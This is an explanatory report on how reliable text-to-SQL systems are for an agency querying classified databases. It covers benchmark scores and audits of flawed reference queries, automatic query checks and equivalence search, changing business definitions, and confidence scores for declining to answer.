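Scores have risen quickly. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported Google's figures of 80.04% for its own Gemini-SQL2, about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and about 70.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best score on the leaderboard was 82% by late August. It also put GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 in the mid-80s, but its chart plots those models on a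 corrected version of some of BIRD's questions, so their scores can't be ranked with the others.

On that corrected set, Zhu and colleagues report that a model they trained, ReViSQL-K2.6, exceeded the human score. It wrote 16 queries for each question and took one from the largest group that agreed, at $0.56 per question. This is an advance, but the comparison with humans is inexact because the humans answered BIRD's original questions. The team also helped correct both the test questions and the model's training data, so the model may have learned the team's conventions.

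Spider 2.0 is meant to be closer to business use. Its databases often have more than 1,000 columns, and its queries can run to over 100 lines. When the benchmark first appeared, an agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the tasks, compared with 73.0% on BIRD. By the end of May 2026, the best entry for the Snow version on the leaderboard at XLANG Lab's Spider 2.0 website, a system called Native mini, had 90.31%. The next two had 86.28% and 84.10%.

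Those entries are elaborate systems from companies that worked specifically on this benchmark. The benchmark's own simple agent scored 25.78% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 31.08% with Qwen3-Coder. Both models are older, so some of the gap comes from the models rather than the software around them. XLANG Lab also published the correct results for all the examples in December 2024 so that developers could test their systems. Developers could therefore tune their systems to the test, which they could not do with an agency's own questions.

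For private data, the most detailed recent figures come from Varadharajan and colleagues, who built 900 test questions on the production database of the software company DevRev. Their own system answered 91.7% correctly, and the next-best system they tested answered about 37%. The same team designed the questions and the winning system, so the gap probably overstates the system's general advantage. Still, the results suggest that a system built for that kind of data can do well on a private database, and that other systems may do much worse.

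Models also score low on other tests of business conditions. In PromptQL's *The Data Agent Benchmark*, from a study with UC Berkeley, the best of five frontier models failed 62% of the time. The benchmark has only 54 questions, and PromptQL sells products in this area. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo et al., 2026) tested tasks that take several turns of conversation, and GPT-5 completed 8.67% of them in one setting and 17.00% in another. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models may do better. The result is still relevant because operators ask follow-up questions, which most benchmarks leave out.

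### Why private databases are harder

Part of the difficulty comes from the structure of the data. Every table in Spider 2.0-Snow is a flat grid, but a single field in DevRev's database can hold a list of records, which can contain further records up to four levels deep. For example, the entry for a customer ticket has a list of links, each of which may point to another ticket, a fault report or a planned improvement. A query has to unpack the list and keep only the right type of link. Unpacking produces one row for each item, so the query can double count, as it can with a join.

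Short codes and numbers are another problem. An integer in DevRev's database may be a count, or it may be a yes-or-no flag stored as 1 or 0. DevRev's fields come with English descriptions that explain which it is. Many databases lack such descriptions, and only 5% of the tables in Spider 2.0-Snow have any. PromptQL likewise says business data depends on knowledge that "lives in people's heads".

In *CoeusBI*, Lian, Li and colleagues describe similar trouble at Baidu, where thousands of employees use a natural-language system every day. They found that frequent joins made the generated SQL less accurate and that very wide tables made it harder to choose columns. Their system prepares combined tables in advance so the model can write a simple query to one of them. This seems a good approach for common questions, but as with a semantic layer, an error in a combined table would reach everyone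 who uses it.

### The audit of the reference queries

All these scores depend on the reference queries being right. Jin and colleagues checked them for 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development questions, and for the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow whose reference queries were public.

They started with an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model. For each question, the agent ran up to 30 rounds of small queries against the database and reported whether the reference query was correct and the question clear. Two of the authors then independently checked every example the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. They also searched the same databases for repeats of the mistakes they had found, and added errors that SQL experts from another team, Arcwise, had already reported in BIRD.

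They found errors in 263 of the 498 BIRD examples (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider examples (62.8%). The most common cause in both was limited understanding of the data or schema, which affected about 58% of the flawed examples. Wrong assumptions about the database also caused many of the model failures that Tian and Zhang studied, so people and models seem to have trouble with the same part of the task.

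Human reviewers made the final judgements, which matters because the agent was wrong fairly often. They confirmed errors in 228 of the 274 examples it flagged on BIRD. The agent also missed 23 of the 161 errors that Arcwise had reported. Since the reviewers did not check every unflagged example by hand, some errors probably remain among those examples.

However, the audit counts unclear questions as errors, as well as wrong queries. Seven Spider examples count as flawed because the reference query removes quotation marks from the output, a step the question doesn't mention. Some decisions were also close. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, an earlier version of the audit by Jin, Choi and colleagues, reported errors in 80 Spider 2.0-Snow examples (66.1%), compared with 76 (62.8%) in the later version. XLANG Lab updated its reference queries in October 2025, after the audit, so the 62.8%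 figure describes the older version of the benchmark. Even so, a few borderline cases would not change the conclusion that about half or more of the examples had a problem.

To see how much errors in BIRD mattered, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random examples from its development set and corrected the 48 that had errors. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 of the accompanying hints, often more than one of these in the same example. Then they ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions.

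Twelve of the systems scored higher on the corrected questions and four scored lower. The relative changes ranged from −7% to +31%. CHESS had the largest gain, from 62% to 81%, and SFT CodeS-15B had the largest loss, from 56% to 52%. The order changed a great deal:

| System | Rank on original questions | Rank on corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
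| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

GSR fell nine places even though its score rose slightly, because most of the others rose more. The ranking on the original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on BIRD's full development set (1 would mean an identical order), but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected questions.

With only 100 questions, a score of 81% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the new ranking doesn't establish which of two close systems is better. But each system was tested on the same 100 questions before and after the corrections, so the choice of questions can't explain the changes.

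### What a quoted accuracy means

A benchmark score measures how often a system agrees with the annotators. If an annotator had forgotten DISTINCT in the port question, the reference query would have returned 3. The benchmark would then have marked the correct answer, 2, as wrong and given a point to any system that made the same mistake as the annotator.

In five of the BIRD questions that the audit changed in CHESS's favour, the annotators had left DISTINCT out of a count. In four questions, OpenSearch-SQL and the annotators had both left it out, so the benchmark marked the system's wrong counts as correct.

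Alrashed and colleagues examined apparent failures on Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark, KaggleDBQA, and traced more than two-thirds of them to the same problem, flawed labels. This suggests that raw scores often understate how accurate good systems are. But adding a fixed number of points to every score would not fix this, because four of the 16 systems in the audit lost accuracy after the corrections.

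The human score of 92.96% also looks odd next to an error rate above 50%. Perhaps the people who took the test made the same assumptions as the annotators, or many of the errors did not change the results on BIRD's data. In either case, the score is not a reliable measure of how often a careful expert is right.

Comparisons between two versions of one system are more reliable, because both are tested on the same flawed questions. But a few wrong reference queries could still hide or reverse a small difference, such as the 0.1 points that Li and colleagues lost by using less similar examples.

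The errors may also affect the models. Zhu and colleagues audited about 2,500 of BIRD's training examples and found that 52.1% had a wrong reference query. A model trained on these examples could learn the annotators' mistakes. An agency runs the same risk if it fine-tunes a model on its own queries without checking them, including the old ones.

### Measuring the error rate on a classified database

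A high score on even a perfectly marked public benchmark would be weak evidence of accuracy on a classified database. CHESS with GPT-4o tied for first place on the corrected BIRD questions with 81%, but the same combination scored 1.28% on the Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard. The difference in SQL dialect may explain part of this drop, and the rest probably comes from larger schemas and harder questions. A classified database could differ from BIRD in these ways too.

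Most BIRD scores also rely on hints that come with the questions, such as a note on which code stands for which type of school. In May 2024, an IBM system scored 67.86% with the hints and 57.13% without them. That system is old, but operators still won't type such hints and may not know them. Public benchmarks also give every user the whole database, while two operators on a classified system can have different authorised views.

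An agency would therefore need its own test. It should start from questions that operators have asked, because questions that developers invent tend to follow the schema's wording. A data specialist with the right clearance could ask the operator what each question meant, preferably before the operator has seen an answer. If two readings are reasonable, the test should record both and note that the system should have asked which one the operator meant.

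Experts who know the tables then have to write the reference queries, and even careful review can miss errors. BIRD's annotators worked double-blind and experts reviewed the results. Spider 2.0's team corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of checks and 5% in a second. Many errors survived both processes. The agency's experts should run small queries to test each assumption about the data, as the audit did. An agent could help. The audit's agent cost $0.44 per example on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider, but a closed network would need a different model, and the agency would have to check how often that model's warnings were right.

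The test also needs data on which wrong queries give wrong results. One BIRD question is about the slowest lap in a race, and the database stores lap times as text. A query that sorts them as text puts an 11-minute lap before a two-minute one. BIRD's data did not expose this error, so Jin and colleagues added an 11-minute lap. For the port question, a test copy should include a tanker sighted twice, a ship with no flag and a sighting late on Sunday. Formal equivalence checking, which compares two queries over all possible data, can find such differences without special rows, but it too needs a correct reference query.

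The agency should run each question under several authorised views and mark the written answer separately from the query. It should also separate the failures that an operator can see from those that he or she can't. Let C be the number of correct answers, F the number of visible failures, such as error messages, and W the number of wrong answers that appear without warning. Then:

```
accuracy          = C / (C + F + W)
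silent error rate = W / (C + W)
```

Suppose a system answers 320 of 400 test questions correctly, fails visibly on 30 and makes silent errors on 50. Its accuracy is 80%, and 13.5% of the answers that operators see are wrong. Another system with the same accuracy might have 70 visible failures and 10 silent errors, so that 3% of its answers are wrong. An agency would probably prefer the second system, but could not tell the two apart by their accuracy scores.

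With 400 questions, the margin of error on an accuracy of 80% is about four points either way. Reducing it to two points takes about 1,500 questions, and someone with the clearance and the time must write a reference query for each. A smaller test can still show that a system is bad, but it can't show that silent errors are rare. Even if 100 test questions produced no silent errors, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

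## Checking a query automatically when no correct answer is known

When an operator asks a new question, an automatic check can use only the question, the schema, the data and one or more generated queries. The table lists seven kinds of check, ordered roughly by how much input they need. Its last column refers to the faulty port queries from the table of common mistakes.

| Check | What it needs | Port errors it can catch |
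|---|---|---|
| Syntax and execution | the database | none |
| Rules from the question's wording | a list of key words | none, as the question stands |
| Structural checks | the schema and its keys | double counting |
| Agreement | several generated queries | any error that most of the queries avoid |
| A second model as judge | another model call | potentially any, with false alarms |
| Translating the query back | a translator and a comparison | wrong column, wrong time window, missing condition, double counting |
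| Fixed properties of the result | facts about what the answer must look like | any error that gives an impossible number |

### Syntax, execution and wording

Tian and Zhang's system, PV-SQL, starts with the checks that take the least computation. It finds syntax errors with EXPLAIN, a database command that plans a query without running it, and then runs the query to find faults such as division by zero. The faulty port queries pass both steps because each one is valid SQL.

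The next step uses ten types of rule to check the query against the question's wording. A program searches the question for certain words, then looks for matching SQL in the query. For example, "top 3" requires a sort and a LIMIT, "percentage" requires a division, and "unique" or "different" requires DISTINCT or GROUP BY. In one of Tian and Zhang's examples, about the top three product categories of 2023, the model's query had no limit and no condition on the year. The check reported both omissions, and the model fixed them. The system allows up to five rounds of repair.

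The port question triggers only the rule for "how many", which checks for a COUNT. The query without DISTINCT has one, so it passes. If the operator had typed "how many different tankers", the program would have caught the mistake. Even then, it would accept `COUNT(DISTINCT s.day)`, which counts days, because it checks only for the word DISTINCT.

Tian and Zhang kept the rules narrow because a false alarm can lead the model to spoil a correct query. On BIRD, 99.4% of the reference queries satisfied every rule the program drew from their questions. This is good evidence that false alarms are rare, but it doesn't show that the rules find many errors. BIRD's many flawed reference queries evidently satisfy the rules too.

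Removing the checks and repairs lowered PV-SQL's accuracy from 65.1% to 61.8% on BIRD and from 77.7% to 77.0% on Spider. The full system, which also probes the database, cut errors from misunderstanding the database by 42%, but errors from misreading the question by only 6%.

### Joins and grouping

Li and colleagues' system passes every query through a chain of eight small programs. The first checks syntax, and the others look for faults such as unusual join conditions, misplaced sorting, wrong date functions, missing NULL guards, and empty results. A program that finds a fault gives the model a specific instruction for fixing it. Removing the chain lowered accuracy on BIRD from 73.5% to 71.4%.

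The checks would miss most of the port errors. The join from sightings to vessels is ordinary, so it wouldn't trigger a check. The query that looks for 'Port P' instead of 'P' wouldn't trigger the check for empty results, because that check looks for results with no rows, and a COUNT always returns one row, here containing 0.

One of the programs can change a correct answer. If a query finds the largest ship by comparing each tonnage with the maximum, the program has the model rewrite the query to sort the ships and keep only the top row, which is meant to run faster. But if Birch and Cedar tie for the largest at 40,000 tons, the original query returns both ships and the new one returns only one. Each query also goes through the chain only once, so a late repair can bring back a fault that an earlier program checks for.

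Catching the missing DISTINCT requires a check that uses the schema's keys. In the port database, a ship's name appears only once in the vessels table but can appear many times in the sightings table. A program could therefore flag any query that joins the two and counts or adds up a vessel column without reducing the rows to one per ship. It would also flag a correct query from an operator who wanted the number of sightings, so a flag should lead to a question rather than an automatic repair.

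Varadharajan and colleagues give this job to a small language model, which reads the query before the database runs it. It checks whether the joins use proper keys, whether DISTINCT or GROUP BY is in the right place, and whether the query has the right "grain", meaning the unit it counts (ships or sightings, for instance). This is aimed at the port error, but their main ablation tests do not isolate how much it helps. Removing a separate chain of fixed checks lowered accuracy by 5.9 points and raised the average number of database runs per question from 1.2 to 2.8. One of those fixed checks rejects every query that uses LIKE, SQL's operator for partial matches, because loose matching can silently select the wrong values, but someone who remembers only part of a ship's name would need LIKE.

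### Agreement among several queries

Agreement among generated queries can expose errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If 3 of 24 queries use week 11 and the rest use week 12, a majority vote selects week 12. On BIRD, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.954 between accuracy and the share of queries that returned the most common result. Agreement is therefore a useful sign of accuracy, and some systems give no answer when it falls below a threshold.

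Agreement among candidate queries is much less useful when they share the cause of an error. For example, a misleading column name appears in every prompt, so most of the queries may use the wrong column. In Li and colleagues' full system, at least one candidate was correct for 81.6% of the BIRD questions. For the other 18.4%, every candidate was wrong by BIRD's marking, so even a large majority would have been for a wrong answer.

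Whether two queries agree also depends on the data. If nobody sighted a tanker twice in a given week, the port queries with and without DISTINCT would return the same result, and a system that groups queries by result would count them as votes for the same answer.

### A second model as judge

A model can check whether the query matches the question. In principle it could catch any of the port errors, but the measured results are mixed.

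When agreement is low, Li and colleagues have a model compare queries from the two largest groups. They include each query's level of support in the prompt and instruct the model to trust the more popular one unless it finds a logical fault. They run the comparison three times and take the majority verdict. Compared with simple voting, this raised accuracy on BIRD by 0.7 to 1.0 points, depending on the model.

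Tian and Zhang also tried using a model instead of their wording rules to judge queries. Accuracy on BIRD was 59.1%, lower than the 61.8% they got with no checking or repair. A judge that rejects correct queries can lower accuracy, because each rejection triggers a rewrite of a query that was already right.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, measured those false rejections. Their test set had 104 generated queries that broke a written definition and 33 that agreed with it on every test database. Two open models used as judges rejected almost every query, right or wrong. The first, gpt-oss-20b, rejected 103 of the wrong queries and 29 of the 33 right ones. The second, gemma-4-12b, rejected all 104 wrong queries and 32 of the right ones.

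With a stricter prompt, which required a concrete counterexample and included the query's result, gpt-oss-20b now rejected only one of the right queries but missed 36 of the wrong ones. The best prompt for gemma-4-12b, chosen by a rule fixed before the test, still led it to reject 25 of the 33 right queries. Both models are small, and larger ones may judge better, but an agency might run models like these on a closed network.

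Some published accuracy figures also depend on a model judge. Varadharajan and colleagues used GPT-5.2 both to write the queries on the DevRev database and to decide which results answered the question. To count as correct, a query also had to pass their own chain of fixed checks, which may have lowered the rival systems' scores. Their 91.7% is therefore weaker evidence than a score against carefully checked reference queries.

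### Translating the query back into words

Back-translation describes the query in ordinary language and compares that description with the operator's question. LADDER paraphrased queries but left the comparison to the user, whereas in an automatic check a program or a model makes it.

An exact translation of the port query without DISTINCT is "the number of sightings, in port P in week 12, of tankers with a foreign flag". The operator asked for a number of tankers, so the comparison should find a mismatch. But a model might write "the number of foreign tankers sighted in port P in week 12", which also describes the correct query, and the comparison would then miss the error. The risk is greater if the model can see the operator's question, because it may repeat the question's wording. It is safer to translate the query with a fixed program, or at least with a model that has not seen the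 question.

An exact translation would also reveal a wrong column, a wrong week or a missing condition, but not a wrong stored value, because a condition on 'Port P' looks normal in words. The comparison is another weak point, because a model making it can raise the same false alarms as any other model judge.

TS-SQL is the measured method most similar to back-translation. It translates the query into Python instead of English and uses the Python version to create tests. Tian and Zhang rebuilt it from its published prompts. With GPT-4o it scored 57.4% on BIRD, compared with 52.2% for the model alone and 65.1% for PV-SQL. They object that a model also writes the tests, so its mistakes can accumulate. TS-SQL compares programs, not descriptions, so its gain is only indirect evidence about back-translation.

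### Properties the result should have

Some facts about an answer are known before the query runs. For example, a "how many" question should return one row with one whole number. *VeriPIE* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a set of such expectations an answer contract. The system is designed for financial analysis, where a query that silently leaves out transactions can still return a believable total.

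VeriPIE writes half of its candidate queries directly in SQL. For the other half, the model writes a plan of numbered steps, such as scanning a table, filtering its rows or joining it to another table. A program written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, checks that each step uses columns that exist at that point and compares values of compatible types. If the plan passes, the program translates it into SQL. If it fails, the model gets a message about the faulty step and revises the plan, and the program checks it again.

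The model also proposes part of an answer contract with each plan, stating what it expects of the answer. The system keeps a proposed item only if more than half of the attempts agree on it, then checks the candidates against the resulting contract. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the contract can still include a mistaken expectation if most attempts share it.

Handwritten rules can also check a query. One of VeriPIE's rules covers questions that define an average as a total divided by the number of all rows. It flags a query that uses SQL's AVG function instead of that formula, because AVG skips blank values. If one of five ships has no recorded tonnage, for example, AVG divides the total by four instead of five. PV-SQL's rule for the word "average" checks for AVG, so on such a question it might lead the model to make this error.

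For the port question, both 2 and 3 satisfy a contract that requires one whole number. A stronger property is that the number of foreign tankers in port P can't be more than 2, because the vessels table lists only two. Checking this would expose the missing DISTINCT, the count of days and the missing flag condition, since all three return 3. Another property is that the counts of foreign and home tankers should add up to the count of all tankers. If Cedar's flag is blank, they add up to 2 instead of 3, which points to the blank.

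Such properties work well in a tiny example but can miss errors in a larger table. If the table contains 400 foreign tankers, a limit of 400 would almost never catch a double count. The extra queries that supply the limit have to run under the operator's own access rights, as database probes do.

### Comparing two queries on every possible database

Grouping by result compares queries only on today's data. Formal equivalence is much stricter. Two queries A and B are equivalent if they return the same result on every database the schema allows:

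```
A ≡ B   means   A(D) = B(D)   for every allowed database D
```

A database on which two queries return different results is a counterexample, which proves that the queries are not equivalent. For the port queries with and without DISTINCT, a small counterexample has one foreign tanker in the vessels table and two sightings of that tanker in port P in week 12. The query with DISTINCT returns 1 and the other returns 2. The two queries always agree if every table has at most one row, because the database cannot record two sightings of the same vessel.

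The problem is undecidable for SQL in general, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every pair of queries. A program that tried larger and larger databases would eventually find a counterexample if there was one, but would never finish if there was none. A proof is still possible for many pairs.

Practical tools therefore limit each table to at most K rows. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, built from an earlier checker called VeriEQL. The tool treats every value in the database as an unknown and expresses what each query would return as logical and arithmetic conditions. It then adds the condition that the two results differ. A program called a solver searches for values that satisfy all these conditions. In the paper's simplest example, one query selects ids above 1 and the other selects ids above 2. With a single row, the solver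 finds the id 2, which only the first query returns.

SpotIt starts with K = 1 and increases it. When the solver finds a counterexample, the tool builds that database and runs both queries on it, in case the logical conditions do not match SQL's behaviour exactly. Between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples passed this test.

The tool either finds a valid counterexample, finds none up to the size limit, or reaches no result because it ran out of time or doesn't support some part of the SQL. Finding none up to the size limit doesn't prove that the two queries are equivalent. Suppose one query lists all foreign tankers and another does the same but ends in `LIMIT 20`. They return the same results on every database with at most five rows in each table, but not on one with 21 foreign tankers.

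Whether two queries are equivalent also depends on which databases are allowed. If a rule of the port database permits only one sighting per ship, port and week, the counterexample above is impossible and the queries with and without DISTINCT are equivalent. The tool must be given such rules. Zhu, Chen and colleagues tried another generator of test databases, ParSEval, on eight queries about sales and refunds. It produced no usable counterexample in the time allowed, because the databases it generated had malformed dates or dates in an unsupported format.

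The search needs only the queries and the schema, not real records, which is an advantage for classified work. A person without access to the real sightings could examine an invented tanker with two invented sightings, as long as the queries themselves contain nothing secret.

### What SpotIt found about benchmark scores

Klopfenstein and colleagues obtained the queries that ten text-to-SQL systems had written for BIRD's development questions. For every query that had returned the same result as the reference query on BIRD's own database, SpotIt searched for another database, with up to five rows per table, on which the two queries would return different results.

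Accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The top system, a version of CSC-SQL, went from 71.3% to 58.8% and dropped to third place. When the researchers also tried the counterexamples found for other systems, its accuracy fell to 57.8% and it dropped to fourth. In total, 207 of its queries had passed BIRD's test but differed from the reference query on some database.

The search took less than four seconds on average when it found a counterexample, and it supported about 94% to 97% of the query pairs. Raising the limit from one row to two produced many more counterexamples, but going beyond three produced few more. The missing DISTINCT needs exactly two rows to show up, so such a search finds it easily. On the harder Spider 2.0, the tool supported only 61% of the pairs for one system and 51% for another, mainly because it can't handle window functions, which compute values such as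 running totals.

One BIRD question, similar to the port question, asks how many male patients who were tested between 1995 and 1997 and diagnosed with Behcet's disease did not stay in hospital. The reference query counts examinations, while the generated query uses DISTINCT to count patients. Both return 2 on BIRD's database, but their results would differ if a patient had two examinations. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both readings reasonable, since a hospital might be interested in its workload or in the number of patients.

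The lower scores are not necessarily more accurate. Among 50 of CSC-SQL's differing queries checked by hand, the generated query was wrong in 26%, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference query was at fault in more than half. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed BIRD's test but differed from the reference query under SpotIt. The reference query was at fault for 31 of these, the question was ambiguous for three, and the systems were wrong on only two. These results support the finding by Jin and colleagues that about half of the BIRD examples they checked had flaws.

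### Using the search on live questions

A live question has no reference query, but the same kind of search can compare the candidates with each other. Jha and colleagues use it to split groups of queries that return the same result on the current data. In their example, two candidates look for accounts with no matching payment, one using NOT IN and the other NOT EXISTS. They agree until someone enters a payment with a blank account number. The NOT IN query then gives a wrong answer, for the same reason as with a blank vessel name in the sightings table.

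VeriPIE searches databases of up to two rows per table and spends at most eight seconds on each pair of SQL queries. On Spider, with every system using the same model, it scored 72.1%, compared with 65.7% for Li and colleagues' DeepEye-SQL. On BIRD, VeriPIE scored 68.9% and DeepEye-SQL scored 68.5%. An older method, DIN-SQL, came within two correct answers of VeriPIE on Spider and took 12 seconds per question, compared with VeriPIE's 40.

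The search accounted for less than half of the gain on Spider. Choosing by results alone from the same mixed set of candidates scored 71.3%, so the structural comparison and the search together added about 0.8 points, or eight questions. Each figure comes from a single run, and a difference that small could be chance. Every setting also kept the question-based safeguards, so these results don't show how much the answer contracts contribute.

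Jha and colleagues hypothesize that the gain is smaller on BIRD because of the scoring. Spider's test, unlike BIRD's, can reward a system for choosing the better of two queries that give the same result on one database, because it runs each query on several.

A counterexample still doesn't determine which query the system should choose. The invented tanker with two sightings shows that the port queries count different things, but the operator may have wanted either. And if every candidate uses the ship's flag to decide what counts as "foreign" when the operator meant the owner, the candidates can all be equivalent and all wrong. The search is most useful for finding where the question has more than one reading, so that the interface can ask the operator which one they meant.

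### When the definitions change

A query can also become wrong without anybody editing it. Suppose the naval staff redefine a "foreign" ship as one with a foreign owner, whatever its flag. If Birch and Cedar have foreign owners and Alder does not, the old port query still returns the correct answer, 2. If Alder's owner then sells it to a foreign company, the correct answer becomes 3, but the old query still returns 2.

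Zhu, Chen and colleagues studied this with invented sales records. In one example, a sale of 100 in January is followed by a refund of 20 in February. January's sales are 100 if the company subtracts refunds in the month they occur, and 80 if it subtracts them from the month of the original sale. If the company switches from the first rule to the second, an old query for January still returns 100. In a month without later refunds, nobody would notice that the query was out of date.

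They wrote each definition as a program and tested queries against it on small databases that satisfy the business's rules. To isolate the effect of changing a definition, they ran queries that were correct under the old definition on 38 such databases. The table shows how often the results violated the new definition.

| What changed | Databases with a wrong result (of 38) |
|---|---|
| Whether the figure includes tax | 20 |
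| Which month a refund belongs to | 11 |
| Which date sets the exchange rate | 3 |
| Which sales count | 3 |
| Only the documentation | 0 |

These counts depend on which databases the researchers chose to build, so they don't estimate how often such errors occur in practice. But they show that a single comparison on current data can easily miss a changed definition. For example, the old query still gave the right result on 35 of the 38 databases after a change to the exchange-rate date.

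In a larger test, two small models wrote queries for 32 new pairs of old and new definitions. Of 192 combinations of a query and a definition, 144 were wrong, and 63 of those gave the right figure on the current data. Eight test databases chosen to exercise each part of the definition exposed 137 of the 144, while eight chosen without regard to the definition exposed 127. Neither method rejected any of the 36 queries that agreed with the definition throughout.

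However, many generated queries were wrong even before the definition changed. In an earlier pilot, 34 of 48 queries violated the old definition they were written for, and 42 violated the new one. The larger tests are therefore better evidence about finding errors than about how often a new definition makes a correct query wrong.

An agency that has its definitions in this form could build a semantic layer from them and compile queries directly, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues recommend when the layer can express the whole request. The tests would then be for everything outside the layer, including freely generated queries, banks of approved queries like the one in the UK supply-chain prototype, and the solved examples in prompts. If the definition of "foreign" changes, the agency should retest all of these, along with any model fine-tuned on old queries.

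The old query is sometimes still correct, though, because an operator who wants to reproduce last year's report needs last year's definition. The system therefore has to keep the old versions and determine which one a question requires. If it can't, it should treat the case as unresolved.

### Comparing the written answer with the result

Errors in the written answer are easier to check for, because the answer can be compared with the result table. A deterministic check, which always gives the same verdict on the same input, can extract every number, name and date from the answer and look for each in the table. It needs a short list of permitted calculations, such as totals and row counts, because a correct answer may contain a number that does not appear in any cell.

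If the query returns 2 and the model writes "Three foreign tankers", the sentence fails the check. It also fails if it names Dogwood, a ship that isn't in the result. The model could have picked up the name from an earlier question or a probe of the database, so the check also catches some accidental disclosures.

Verbs are harder. "Two foreign tankers arrived in port P this week" passes, because the number is right and "arrived" is not a value in the table. A template avoids the problem by having a program write the sentence from the fields of the query:

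```
Tankers with a foreign flag sighted in port P, week 12: 2
```

The program can use fixed wording for results that are easy to misread. For a result of 0, it can write "no sightings on record" instead of "no tankers in port". If a list has exactly as many rows as its LIMIT allows, the program can add that there may be more. This is straightforward with a menu of operations or a semantic layer, where the fields have known meanings. For freely written SQL, the program would first need a reliable way to translate the query into words.

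The check covers only the link between the result and the answer, so an accurate report of a wrong result passes.

### How many wrong queries remain

How far a checker can be trusted depends on both the checker itself and how many of the queries are wrong. For example, suppose a system writes 1,000 queries, of which 200 are wrong, and a checker flags 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

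| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Pass one checker | 60 | 720 | 780 | 7.7% |
| Pass a second, independent checker as well | 18 | 648 | 666 | 2.7% |
| Pass a second checker that makes the same mistakes | 60 | 720 | 780 | 7.7% |

One checker reduces the share of wrong answers from one in five to about one in thirteen, but it also flags 80 correct queries, more than a third of its flags. Two independent checkers flag 334 queries in total, 152 of them correct, so someone has to handle a third of all questions.

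With w for the share of queries that are wrong, d for the share of wrong queries the checker flags, and f for the share of right queries it flags, the general formula is:

```
share wrong after passing = w(1 − d) / [ w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f) ]
```

The rates in the example are close to measured ones. With the stricter prompt, the gpt-oss-20b judge flagged 65% of the wrong queries and 3% of the right ones. At those rates, about 8% of the queries that pass would be wrong.

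As query writing improves, a larger share of the checker's flags are false alarms. If only 50 of the 1,000 queries are wrong, 1.7% of the answers that pass one check are wrong. But the checker flags 35 wrong queries and 95 right ones, so nearly three in four flags are false alarms, and operators may start to ignore them.

The 2.7% depends on the second checker catching 70% of the wrong queries that the first one missed. That is unlikely if both are language models reading the same schema with a mislabelled column. A rule about keys and a model judge probably have less in common, but any two checkers may fail on the same ambiguous word. An agency can measure the overlap by running both on test questions with known answers and counting the wrong queries that pass both. In the example, a count near 18 would mean the checkers are close to independent, and a count near 60 would mean the second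 catches almost none of the wrong queries that the first missed.

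## Confidence scores and declining to answer

Unlike the pass-or-flag checks described so far, a confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that should be higher the more likely a query is to be correct. The interface can decline to answer when the score is below a threshold, which researchers call abstention. Abstention replaces some unnoticed wrong answers with visible refusals, but it also withholds some correct answers.

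### Where the score comes from

A language model writes a query one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the port query, after `COUNT(`, it might give `DISTINCT` a probability of 0.6 and `v` 0.4. A program can combine the probabilities of the chosen tokens into a score for the whole query. If it multiplies them, long queries get low scores even when each token is very likely, and 60 tokens at 0.99 each give 0.55. If it averages them, one doubtful token has little effect on the score. Replacing one of the 60 values with 0.4 lowers the average only from 0.99 to 0.98, even if that token determines whether the query counts ships or sightings.

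*Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2025) reduces this problem by leaving out tokens that can't affect the result, such as extra spaces and optional keywords, and by adding together the probabilities of equivalent spellings, such as `!=` and `<>`. Some commercial suppliers don't disclose token probabilities, but an agency that runs an open-weight model on its own network can read them.

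The share of candidate queries that agree, 62.5% in the earlier port example, can also serve as a confidence score. Asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 is even simpler. A second model used as a judge can provide a score too, if it gives a probability instead of a verdict.

Other methods train a small program to predict errors from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to signals from the output improved error detection for two open models, but very slightly on one task and modestly on the other. Neither task involved SQL.

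### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often queries with that score are correct. For example, 80% of the queries that score 0.8 should be correct. Researchers measure calibration error by grouping queries with similar scores, finding the gap between each group's average score and the share of its queries that are correct, and averaging those gaps.

A score also has to rank correct queries above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct query scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If a system is right 80% of the time and gives every query a score of 0.8, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

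Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) adjusted one model's stated confidence with standard methods and cut the calibration error from 0.315 to below 0.05. The AUROC stayed at 0.518 because the adjustment changed the scores but not their order.

### How well the scores work

The table gives AUROC values on BIRD from Entezari Maleki and colleagues and from Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*

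| Score | Richardson | Entezari Maleki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.56–0.58 |
| Agreement among results | 0.61 | 0.66–0.76 |
| Agreement among query texts | 0.68 | not tested |
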